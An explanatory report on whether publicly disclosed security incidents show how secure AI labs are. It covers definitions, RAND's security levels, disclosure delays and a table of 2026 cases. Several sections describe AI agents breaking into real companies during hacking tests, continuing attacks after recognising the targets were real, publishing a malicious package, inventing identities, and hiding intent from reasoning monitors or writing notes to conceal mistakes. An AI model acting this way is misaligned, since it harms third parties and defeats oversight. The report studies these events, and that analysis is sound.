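# Are publicly reported security incidents a reliable guide to how secure AI labs are?

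## What is a security incident, and what is a lab's security posture?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They hold many things other people want, including the models themselves, the research methods behind them and customers' conversations. Outsiders cannot easily inspect how well a lab protects these, so they tend to judge its security by publicly reported incidents.

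In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) repeats this from the same New York Times article, so the claim rests on two anonymous sources. If they are right, the break-in shows that the forum was poorly secured, but by itself it is poor evidence on whether anyone could steal OpenAI's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), which were kept elsewhere.

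The gap matters because much of the concern about lab security is about model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's permission or monitoring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to secure the weights in eleven of the twelve safety policies that AI companies had published by December 2025.

### What counts as an incident

A security incident at a lab is an event in which the lab's systems, secrets, staff or agents have a part in access, exposure or action that nobody authorised. (An agent is an AI system that acts, for instance by running code or using websites, as well as answering questions.)

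Official definitions of a security incident differ, so two labs that had the same events in a year could publish different totals. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which collects definitions from government documents, has both a narrow and a broad definition of *cybersecurity incident*. Under the narrow one, an event counts once somebody has determined that it had an impact on the organisation and calls for response and recovery. The broad one covers anything that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", as well as violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law or security policies. If a lab's filter blocks an attacker at the last step, the event is a near miss, meaning that a control stopped it or that it ended without harm by luck. A near miss like this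 can count under the broad definition but not under the narrow one.

Security researchers also distinguish an incident from the flaw that makes it possible. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, applies standard cybersecurity terms to AI. A weakness is a type of bug that someone could exploit, and a vulnerability is a weakness in an actual system. An attack is a threat that somebody has carried out, and an incident is an occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises the system. Press coverage can blur these distinctions. Fortune (2024) covered the forum break-in in the same story as a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app, which stored users' conversations unencrypted until OpenAI patched it. The flaw was a vulnerability, and would have become an incident only when somebody used it to read another person's conversations.

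*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more unusual definition. Before releasing a model, developers would write a structured argument that it does not endanger national security. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, including a near miss. The proposal concerns released AI systems and has little to do with break-ins at labs, but the idea applies fairly well to those too. An event is evidence against a particular claim, which someone has to state first. For example, the forum break-in directly contradicts the claim that staff discussions are private, but not the claim that criminals cannot reach the weights.

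### Six kinds of incident

Security incidents at labs fall into six kinds: intrusions by outsiders, thefts by insiders, accidental exposures, compromises of suppliers, successful authorised tests, and breaches caused by AI agents.

The forum break-in was an outside intrusion. In an insider theft, the thief already has a login but does something with the material that he isn't authorised to do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, also treats an employee who is allowed to read a research secret but passes it to an outsider as acting without authorisation. Accidental exposure starts without an attacker, for example when someone misconfigures a server, leaves a second, less secure copy of a sensitive file somewhere, or talks too freely at a conference. An internal coding assistant with broad access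 can also show an employee material from a project he isn't allowed to see. When an attacker compromises a supplier, the weakness is in equipment, services or borrowed code that the lab relies on, and the lab's own staff may have made no mistake beyond choosing that supplier.

Authorised tests don't fit the definitions neatly. NIST's phrase "without lawful authority" seems to exclude attacks that the lab has permitted, for example through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Bieringer and colleagues nevertheless count what testers find, with good reason, because the tester has reached something that the lab's controls should have protected, and a thief could have reached it the same way. But a successful test and a theft imply different things about the lab's habits, since a lab that invites attacks will have more successful ones to report than a lab that does not.

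In an agent-caused breach, a lab's own AI agent enters systems it was not authorised to enter. For example, an agent taking a test of its hacking skills might leave the test environment and break into another company's servers. Nobody has attacked the lab, but the breach is still a security incident under NIST's broad definition if the agent violated a law or an acceptable-use policy.

This last kind of incident is evidence about whether a lab can contain its agents. Intrusions, insider thefts, accidental exposures and supplier compromises are evidence about whether it can keep attackers, including disloyal staff, away from its assets. Authorised tests can be evidence about either, depending on whether the tester was trying to get into the weight store or get an agent out of its enclosure. The two problems overlap. A strictly isolated network hampers both thieves and agents, and a password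 left in a test environment could help either. But a lab may be good at one and poor at the other, and an agent's escape through an internet connection that somebody forgot to close is weak evidence that an outsider could have stolen the weights.

### What posture means

People want to learn about a lab's security posture from its incidents. NIST's entry *security posture* defines this as the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems, given its resources (people, hardware, software, policies) and its capabilities to manage its defence and react as the situation changes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's entry of the same name instead defines it as the level of security risk to which a system is exposed.

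The Australian and American definitions give different results when the attackers change and the lab does not. If a foreign intelligence service takes a new interest in a lab, the lab's posture worsens under the Australian definition but stays the same under the American one. Incident counts can rise because defences are poor or because attacks are more frequent, so they don't separate the two senses of posture. The American definition is more useful for judging how well a lab does its own job. It defines posture as how well the lab as a whole prevents, detects and recovers from attacks on everything it needs to protect.

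"Everything" covers at least the weights, research secrets, customer data, internal messages, and the environments in which the lab trains and tests its models. Some of these are harder to guard than others. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a lab can confine them to a limited number of servers. Research secrets are spread across code, documents, chat threads and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable are short enough to be overheard in a phone call. Access to a staff forum therefore doesn't give a hacker direct access to the weights, but it can expose research secrets, and the 2023 hacker did take some.

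Security posture can also be divided by function. NIST lists deterrence, avoidance, prevention, detection, recovery and correction among protective measures, but for most purposes prevention, detection and response are enough. A single incident can be evidence of weak prevention but good detection and response. A lab that notices an intruder within an hour and cuts off their access has failed to keep them out, but has shown that its alarms work and that someone responds to them.

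### RAND's five security levels

How much security a lab needs depends on who is attacking. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should withstand. The attacker sizes refer to a single operation against a single target.

| Level | Attacker to withstand | Size of the operation |
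|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources and much more access |
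| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND hedges its claims about each level. It says a system at SL1 or SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The benchmarks also require more independent layers of security at higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker who gets through one layer of an SL4 system has caused an incident but must still get through three more to reach the weights.

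In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, and its experts disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Work on SL5 has continued since, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements.

RAND defined its security levels only for systems that hold weights, and only against theft or copying, so it is imprecise to say, as people sometimes do, that a whole lab is "at SL3". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for research secrets, and they note that a lab might reasonably pursue level 4 for its weights while keeping its secrets at level 2. Neither scale covers an agent that breaks into someone else's systems, so a lab could in principle rate highly on both and still have weak control over its agents.

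RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker might get at model weights, from stolen passwords to bribery to armed break-in, and stresses that strength on one route does not make up for a gap in another. A system is therefore about as secure as its least secure route. If a criminal gang reached the weights, that incident would prove they were not safe from criminal gangs, whatever else the lab had done well. Failed attacks, however many, could not prove the weights were safe, because some other route might be open.

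### Three inferences from incidents

At minimum, a break-in shows that the system had a specific weakness. RAND's classes of attacker support a slightly broader inference. Each class has all the capacities of the classes before it, so if a lone hacker got into a forum, a state agency presumably could have too. This inference needs some care, because a defence that meets one of RAND's security levels is only likely to succeed. If thousands of people attack a fairly secure system, one may get in by luck.

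Judging a whole lab's security from one incident is a much bolder inference. After the forum break-in, GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* relayed the worry that if a private individual could breach OpenAI's systems, so could foreign adversaries like China. The Star's headline implies something similar. If a weak attacker could breach the forum, a stronger one could too, but it is doubtful that a breach of the forum shows that OpenAI's systems in general are vulnerable. That inference would hold if the forum shared a login system with the model weight storage, or if the messages contained passwords to other systems; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real campaigns typically chain several techniques together. It might also hold if the same careless management was responsible for both. News of a break-in does not by itself show whether any of these conditions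 held.

The third inference uses incident counts to rank labs (this lab has had three incidents and that one none) or to identify a trend (more this year than last). It needs more assumptions than the other two, because the labs or years have to be comparable in how much attackers tried, how much the labs noticed and how much became public. Fortune's story is a small example of how counts can mislead. The forum break-in happened in early 2023 but became public in July 2024, in the same week as the flaw in the Mac app. Anyone counting news reports would have recorded two bad events for OpenAI that week, although one was more than a year old and the other was not an incident.

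How much these errors matter depends on who is making the decision and what they are deciding. A business choosing whether to send confidential documents through a lab's model needs to know how well the lab protects customer data, and a theft of weights might hardly affect it. Investors have to price the risk that the lab loses exclusive control of its weights or research secrets. For legislators considering a mandatory security standard, any one lab matters less than the trend across labs and whether a foreign state could take the weights or an agent could damage a third party. Journalists decide how newsworthy a single event at a company is, and the other groups may have little besides news coverage to go on. Based on the reported facts, the 2023 break-in gave OpenAI's investors a direct reason to worry about research secrets. Its customers had less reason to worry about their chat logs,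 which would have been at risk only if the hacker, or the same lapse, had reached beyond the forum.

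## Which incidents at AI labs have become public, and who revealed them?

Most publicly known security incidents at AI labs came out because someone other than the lab revealed them. The table lists 15 cases in the order they became public, from March 2024 to November 2026. Breaches that a lab announced or confirmed together share a row, and a dash means the date or first source isn't firmly established.

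The cases are a selected sample that leans towards widely reported events and towards 2026, so figures drawn from them describe only part of the public record. The figures can't show how many incidents labs have had.

| Lab | Kind | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it first | What the intruder or agent reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (engineer Linwei Ding) | Insider theft | May 2022 to May 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 | Government | Over 500 confidential files on AI technology |
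| OpenAI (staff forum) | Outside intrusion | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | Press | Staff discussions of OpenAI's technology |
| DeepSeek (open database) | Accidental exposure | — | January 2025 | 29 January 2025 | Researchers | Chat logs and secret keys |
| OpenAI (analytics supplier Mixpanel) | Supplier compromise | November 2025 | By 25 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | Lab | Names and email addresses of developers |
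| Anthropic (restricted model Claude Mythos) | Supplier compromise | April 2026 | — | April 2026 | Press | Use of the model |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Agent-caused breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Victim | Test answers in a production database |
| Anthropic (three breaches) | Agent-caused breach | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Lab | Systems of three organisations |
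| OpenAI (outside testing firm) | Agent-caused breach | — | — | 4 August 2026 | Lab | A target the model took for part of the test |
| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) | Agent-caused breach | — | — | Early August 2026 | Press, probably | Systems of one unnamed company |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (UK government test) | Agents' unsanctioned actions | — | — | By August 2026 | Government | Real software maintainers, without success |
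| OpenAI (German wiki) | Agent-caused breach | — | — | 4 September 2026 | Researchers | A public website, used as a message board |
| Anthropic (fourth breach) | Agent-caused breach | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Lab | A third party's machine and one person's data |
| Google (Gemini) | Agent-caused breach | May 2026 | End of July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Press | Systems of three companies |
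| OpenAI (alleged eavesdropping) | Insider theft, attempted | About 28 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Prosecutors and lab, same day | An executive conference room |
| OpenAI (Australian Medicare portal) | Agent-caused breach | June 2026 | — | By 16 November 2026 | — | Non-public data on government websites |

### Who was first, and how late

It is not certain who first revealed the incident in the Medicare row. In nine of the other 14 rows (64 percent), someone other than the lab revealed the incident first: the press in four, outside researchers in two, governments in two and a victim in one. Labs were first in four. In the remaining case, the alleged eavesdropping at OpenAI, prosecutors and the company went public on the same day.

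With so few rows, a couple of judgement calls can greatly change the share of incidents revealed by others. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that its systems had been attacked, but OpenAI revealed only on 21 July that its agents had carried out the attack. Meta's case is uncertain too. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* credits the news site The Information with first reporting one part of the story and describes Meta as confirming the rest, which suggests that reporters revealed it first. If both cases count as the labs' own disclosures, the share falls to 50 percent. If instead the eavesdropping case is credited to prosecutors, it rises to 71 percent. Splitting Google's Gemini row and Anthropic's July row into three breaches each barely changes the share, giving 11 of 18, or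 61 percent.

The median time from the start of an incident to its publication was three to four months, across the nine rows with a usable start date. The median time from when the lab learned of an incident to its publication was only 9 to 13 days, across the nine rows (mostly the same ones) with a date for that. The second figure is a range because Anthropic named only the month in which it found its fourth breach. Both figures treat the Hugging Face breach as public from 21 July.

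The gap between the two medians suggests that the labs' reluctance to publish explains less of the delay than one might think. In six of the eight rows that have all three dates, the lab took longer to notice the incident than the public then took to learn of it. The exceptions are the forum break-in and the alleged eavesdropping.

Labs look quick to disclose when they were the first to reveal an incident. OpenAI published a day after it received the stolen Mixpanel data, and Anthropic took six days to disclose its first three breaches and at most about five weeks to disclose the fourth. The three longest delays after a lab learned of an incident were in the OpenAI forum incident and Google's Ding and Gemini incidents, all of which somebody else made public. But this comparison is biased in favor of labs that disclose, because the longer a lab keeps quiet, the more time a reporter or prosecutor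 has to reveal the incident first, and the case then counts as someone else's disclosure. The table also omits incidents that labs have successfully kept quiet, and including them would lengthen the median delay.

### The forum break-in: known to staff for 15 months

OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 break-in that April but did not alert the FBI or other law enforcement, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024). The public learned of it more than a year later, when The New York Times broke the story on 4 July 2024.

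According to the Times article, OpenAI's executives stayed silent for two reasons. The hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners, so they saw nobody outside the company to warn. They also believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the break-in a threat to national security.

The first reason is fairly standard, since companies generally tell people about a breach when it affects those people's data. That makes sense as a rule about whom to notify, but a lab that follows it will disclose thefts of customer data and not thefts of its own research. Outsiders who worry mainly about research secrets or model weights would then be least likely to hear about the incidents that concern them. The second reason is weaker because it depends on the company having correctly identified the hacker's motives and connections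 without help from the FBI, and it doesn't account for stronger attackers who could have got in the same way.

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. According to Morris, the company said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, while The Information reported that he was fired over an alleged leak to journalists. The break-in stayed out of the news for 15 months even though the whole staff had heard about it. An incident known only to a small security team could probably stay secret for much longer.

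### Anthropic's search of its own logs

Anthropic revealed breaches caused by its agents after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, its own part in the Hugging Face breach. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its tests of hacking ability the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

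Staff had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could have reached the internet. All the breaches came from "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

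Anthropic considers the breach by Claude Opus 4.7 to have had the most serious impact. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

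Claude Mythos 5 reached more systems by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It first went to some trouble to find an email provider that would let it register an account. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

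By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic itself found the breaches only when it searched for them. So all three could easily have stayed unknown, and OpenAI's announcement probably did more to expose them than any alarm at Anthropic or the affected organisations.

The review also missed a breach from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts (the records of what each model did and wrote), and that this search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs, including the one with the breach, in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

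Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, describes how the incident unfolded. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it found a way out to a third party's machine, used a password from a file there to become an administrator, and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model used up its text allowance.

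Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first scan, but it doesn't rule out milder cases, and it relies on a model's judgement of transcripts from the same family of models. Anthropic's tests of new monitors that read a model's reasoning give some reason for caution. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

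The company also revised its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that everything was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted good evidence that it wasn't one. Although Anthropic was unusually open, someone who read only the July announcement would have had the wrong number of breaches and a milder explanation of them.

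### Google's seven weeks of silence

A very similar accident happened with Google's Gemini in May 2026, during tests by the same outside company. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* summarises the Wall Street Journal article that revealed it. Again, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and somebody had accidentally left internet access on. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others, it searched the web for the fictional company's name, found login credentials in public code repositories, and used them to enter other companies' systems. According to Google, the model stopped each time after determining that the systems were real.

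Irregular informed Google at the end of July, around the time of Anthropic's announcement. Google told the three companies and federal authorities but did not tell the public until the Journal contacted it in the week of 14 September. It confirmed the breaches that Friday. In the meantime, Meta and OpenAI had acknowledged incidents from Irregular's tests and Anthropic had published its fourth incident, so Google almost certainly knew that the public was interested.

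Google said the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a bug bounty. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model's failure to act as its developers intend. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) quotes Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, as objecting that models were going beyond their task and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

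Cable's argument is stronger. In a bug bounty, a system's owner invites people to attack it, and these three companies had invited nobody. The lack of harm is a reason to call the event less serious, but the public could still have learned from it that Google's test setup let an agent out. Anthropic's research model had also stopped on its own, and Anthropic published that case anyway. The two labs had similar incidents involving the same supplier in the same summer, but made opposite decisions about disclosure. If the Journal had not asked, Anthropic would now have four such breaches on the public record and Google would have none.

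### One testing company behind five rows

ComplexDiscovery also links Irregular to Meta's incident and to a separate one that OpenAI reported on 4 August. Together with Anthropic's two rows and Google's, these make up five of the table's 15 rows and involve four labs. Irregular said that Meta's incident arose from the same problem with its test environments that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and it described Google's case in similar terms. The labs share some responsibility, because they could have checked the connections or watched the tests as they ran. But treating the five rows as separate signs of weakness in the industry would count one supplier's mistakes several times.

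Meta has published the least about its case. It confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at another company, which Meta did not name. When ComplexDiscovery reported on the incident, Meta had not released a full incident report or confirmed The Information's claim that the model also altered that company's internal environment.

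Outsiders revealed some of the other agent cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious episode, the institute said, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried unsuccessfully to influence real maintainers of open-source software. This case fits the table awkwardly, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and none of them escaped its sandbox. It does show that a lab's agents can misbehave where outsiders are monitoring them and the lab is not. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a small German wiki.

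The Medicare case concerns Australia's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The complaint also refers to attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. No court has ruled on the allegations.

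### Insiders, suppliers and an open database

The two insider cases became public through criminal charges. According to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*, prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for companies based in China. The files were about the design of the supercomputing data centres where Google trains and runs large models. The government announced the charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The theft had begun almost two years before the public heard of it, and Google was unaware of it for most of that time.

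OpenAI noticed its alleged eavesdropper much sooner. On 30 September 2026 a team that searches for surveillance equipment found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Someone had plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Investigators traced it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 5 October security staff found a second device in a bag that also contained his wallet and ID, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the case became public on 13 October. He has not been convicted.

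OpenAI had a good reason to stay silent for those 13 days. It gradually restricted Alfozan's access and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. On the reported facts, the company's detection and response were strong, but its prevention was weaker. The criminal complaint, as cited in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), alleges that he was near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it, and that the room had no camera when the device was planted. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

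The arrest also led reporters to cover security problems that were not incidents. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays a Reuters investigation in which five people familiar with the matter described years of internal warnings, some of which had reached the board. Staff had complained that too many employees could read internal documentation and that much of the company's code was in one shared repository. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects are in separate, restricted systems and that the repository doesn't contain model weights. Such wide access may well be better evidence of OpenAI's exposure to insiders than the recording device is, but it would not be included in a count of incidents.

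Two other incidents came through suppliers. Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, lost data that included the names and email addresses of developers who use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI announced this itself. In April 2026 the press reported that unauthorised users had got access to Claude Mythos through an outside contractor's environment. Anthropic was offering the model only to selected organisations. Access to a model gives intruders much less than having its weights would, because the lab can cut them off. The security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, that was open to anyone on the internet, and published the finding after DeepSeek had closed it.

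### What is missing

No row shows a confirmed theft of model weights from a lab, which is the loss that RAND's security levels are about, or an intrusion by a foreign intelligence service. The closest public case to a theft of weights was at Fireworks, which has no row because it is an infrastructure company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals broke in twice in October 2026, the second time through a cloud provider, and took customers' billing information and datasets. Inc. Russia includes model weights among the compromised data. Fireworks specialises in open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so a loss of weights would matter mainly for versions that customers had adapted.

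The record is also uneven across labs and countries. Seven rows involve only OpenAI, three involve only Anthropic, and one involves both. Google has two, Meta and DeepSeek have one each, and xAI and the French lab Mistral have none. DeepSeek's database is the only case from outside the United States, and a foreign security company revealed it. ComplexDiscovery covers one other episode at a Chinese lab, in which a test agent running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fetched the answers to its test from a public website. That was cheating rather than a break-in, and it was also revealed by a foreign company, in this case a US testing firm. Chinese and European labs seem unlikely to have had almost no incidents, so their near-absence probably has more to do with who was looking and publishing.

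Nine of the incidents in the table involve agents, and all nine became public after mid-July 2026. The other six span more than two and a half years. They are two insider cases, two supplier compromises, one accidental exposure and one intrusion by an outsider. One outside intrusion is surprisingly few for companies that hold such valuable secrets. The table leaves out attacks that a lab agreed to, such as the successful tests by the security companies Cathedral and Hacktron.

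Even for agent-caused breaches, where the public record is fullest, the labs know of far more cases than the public does. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, stated that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than either OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28, which would be about a third. As IBTimes UK points out, the figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of lost control, not of confirmed cyberattacks. Some of these events may therefore have harmed nobody.

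Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, published by Axios in late September, writing that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may turn out to be duplicates, false alarms or trivial rule-breaking. But if even one in a thousand is as serious as the breaches in the table, the labs are investigating dozens of serious incidents that the public has never heard of.

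## What keeps an incident from becoming public?

Before outsiders can hear of an incident at a lab, it has to pass five filters: detection, recognition of what it is, recording, disclosure (or a leak), and press coverage. Incidents drop out at each one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for AI incidents in general. Its six filters are detection, attribution to an AI system, recording, disclosure, capture by a database, and fit with that database's definitions. The five listed here are more useful for security incidents at labs.

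Small differences in the share of incidents that get through each filter compound into a large difference in the share that become public. If six in ten of the incidents that reached each of the five filters got through it, about 8 percent would become public. At a lab where eight in ten got through each filter, about 33 percent would. The more open lab would appear to have about four times as many incidents, even if both had the same number. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

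An incident can also become public before the lab responsible knows about its role. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### Detection

Organisations often fail to notice that somebody has broken in. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of its 2025 break-in investigations, up from 43 percent the year before. An outside party told them in 34 percent of cases, and the attacker did in 14 percent.

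How a victim learns of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In ransomware cases, where criminals demand payment, the attacker told the victim 44 percent of the time, but a spy has no reason to do so. The median dwell time, which is how long an attacker goes unnoticed in a network, was 14 days across all cases but 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, the average was 393 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that espionage groups target routers and similar devices, which typically lack standard monitoring software and leave investigators little evidence of an intrusion.

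These figures probably understate the problem, because Mandiant's median includes only break-ins that somebody has discovered. Mandiant's clients are also a broad mix of organisations. A leading lab may well watch its network more closely than most of them do, but it probably also attracts more capable spies. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab would not see anything missing.

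Labs also have gaps in how they monitor their own agents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 documented incidents, collects figures on these gaps from the labs' reports. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 percent of samples in the training runs behind two cases it reported. In one case, copies of a model in training wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor caught this after six weeks.

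Partial monitoring is much better at catching repeated problems than single events. If a monitor reads a random fifth of samples and recognises every problem it reads, it has a 20 percent chance of catching something that happens once. If the same thing happens ten times, the chance of catching it at least once is 89 percent. Sampling therefore tends to miss a single breach of another company, even though one such breach can be serious.

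The independent research group Transluce searched public records of web scans and found activity by these rogue agents from March 2026, and possibly from November 2025. The earliest activity known before that was from May 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid also note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all use of its models inside the company, and that OpenAI expects the review of its agents' logs to take months. Some of the incidents that seemed to come in a sudden wave in summer 2026 may therefore have begun well before anyone was looking for them.

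A lab can even weaken its own monitoring through the way it trains its models. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which models penalised for reasoning about misbehaviour kept misbehaving but hid their intent. They add that Anthropic found similar damage in one line of its models after training exposed their reasoning to grading. After such training, a lab could detect fewer incidents even though its agents behaved no better.

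### Recognition

A warning is of little use if nobody understands what it means. During the July attack, Hugging Face's security software combined the first signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but it rated the alert too low and did not call the staff on duty. At OpenAI, an internal team had observed problematic behaviour by agents in late May, more than a month before the attack, but its warning did not lead to an adequate response. Lemieux and Abouzeid trace both failures to what happened after the companies detected a problem.

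Serious intrusions can also start with something that looks trivial. Mandiant describes criminals who specialise in gaining initial access, for example through a malicious advertisement, and then hand that access to a second group that carries out the main attack. The median time between initial access and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that treats the first alert as routine malware may never connect it to the main attack.

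When a lab's agent attacks someone, the victim may recognise the attack without knowing where it came from, as Hugging Face did. An attack can then be noticed and still not be counted against any lab. Transluce found three occasions in May and June 2026 when agents looked for exploitable flaws in data providers' websites after ordinary requests for data had failed. It could link only two of them to OpenAI. This activity probably looked to the people running those sites like the automated probing that any public website gets.

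Insider theft is hard to recognise because the thief has a valid login and opens files as part of the job. The logs may look normal until someone asks why the employee wanted those files.

Whether a lab recognizes a breach as an incident also depends on how it defines the term. Google and Anthropic took opposite views on whether very similar breaches counted as incidents. A lab with a narrower definition will appear to have a better record.

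### Recording

Evidence can disappear before anyone works out what happened. Agents at OpenAI were using an internal software repository as a message board, and on 4 July 2026 their heavy use caused an outage. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board. The agents had set the board up again by 8 July.

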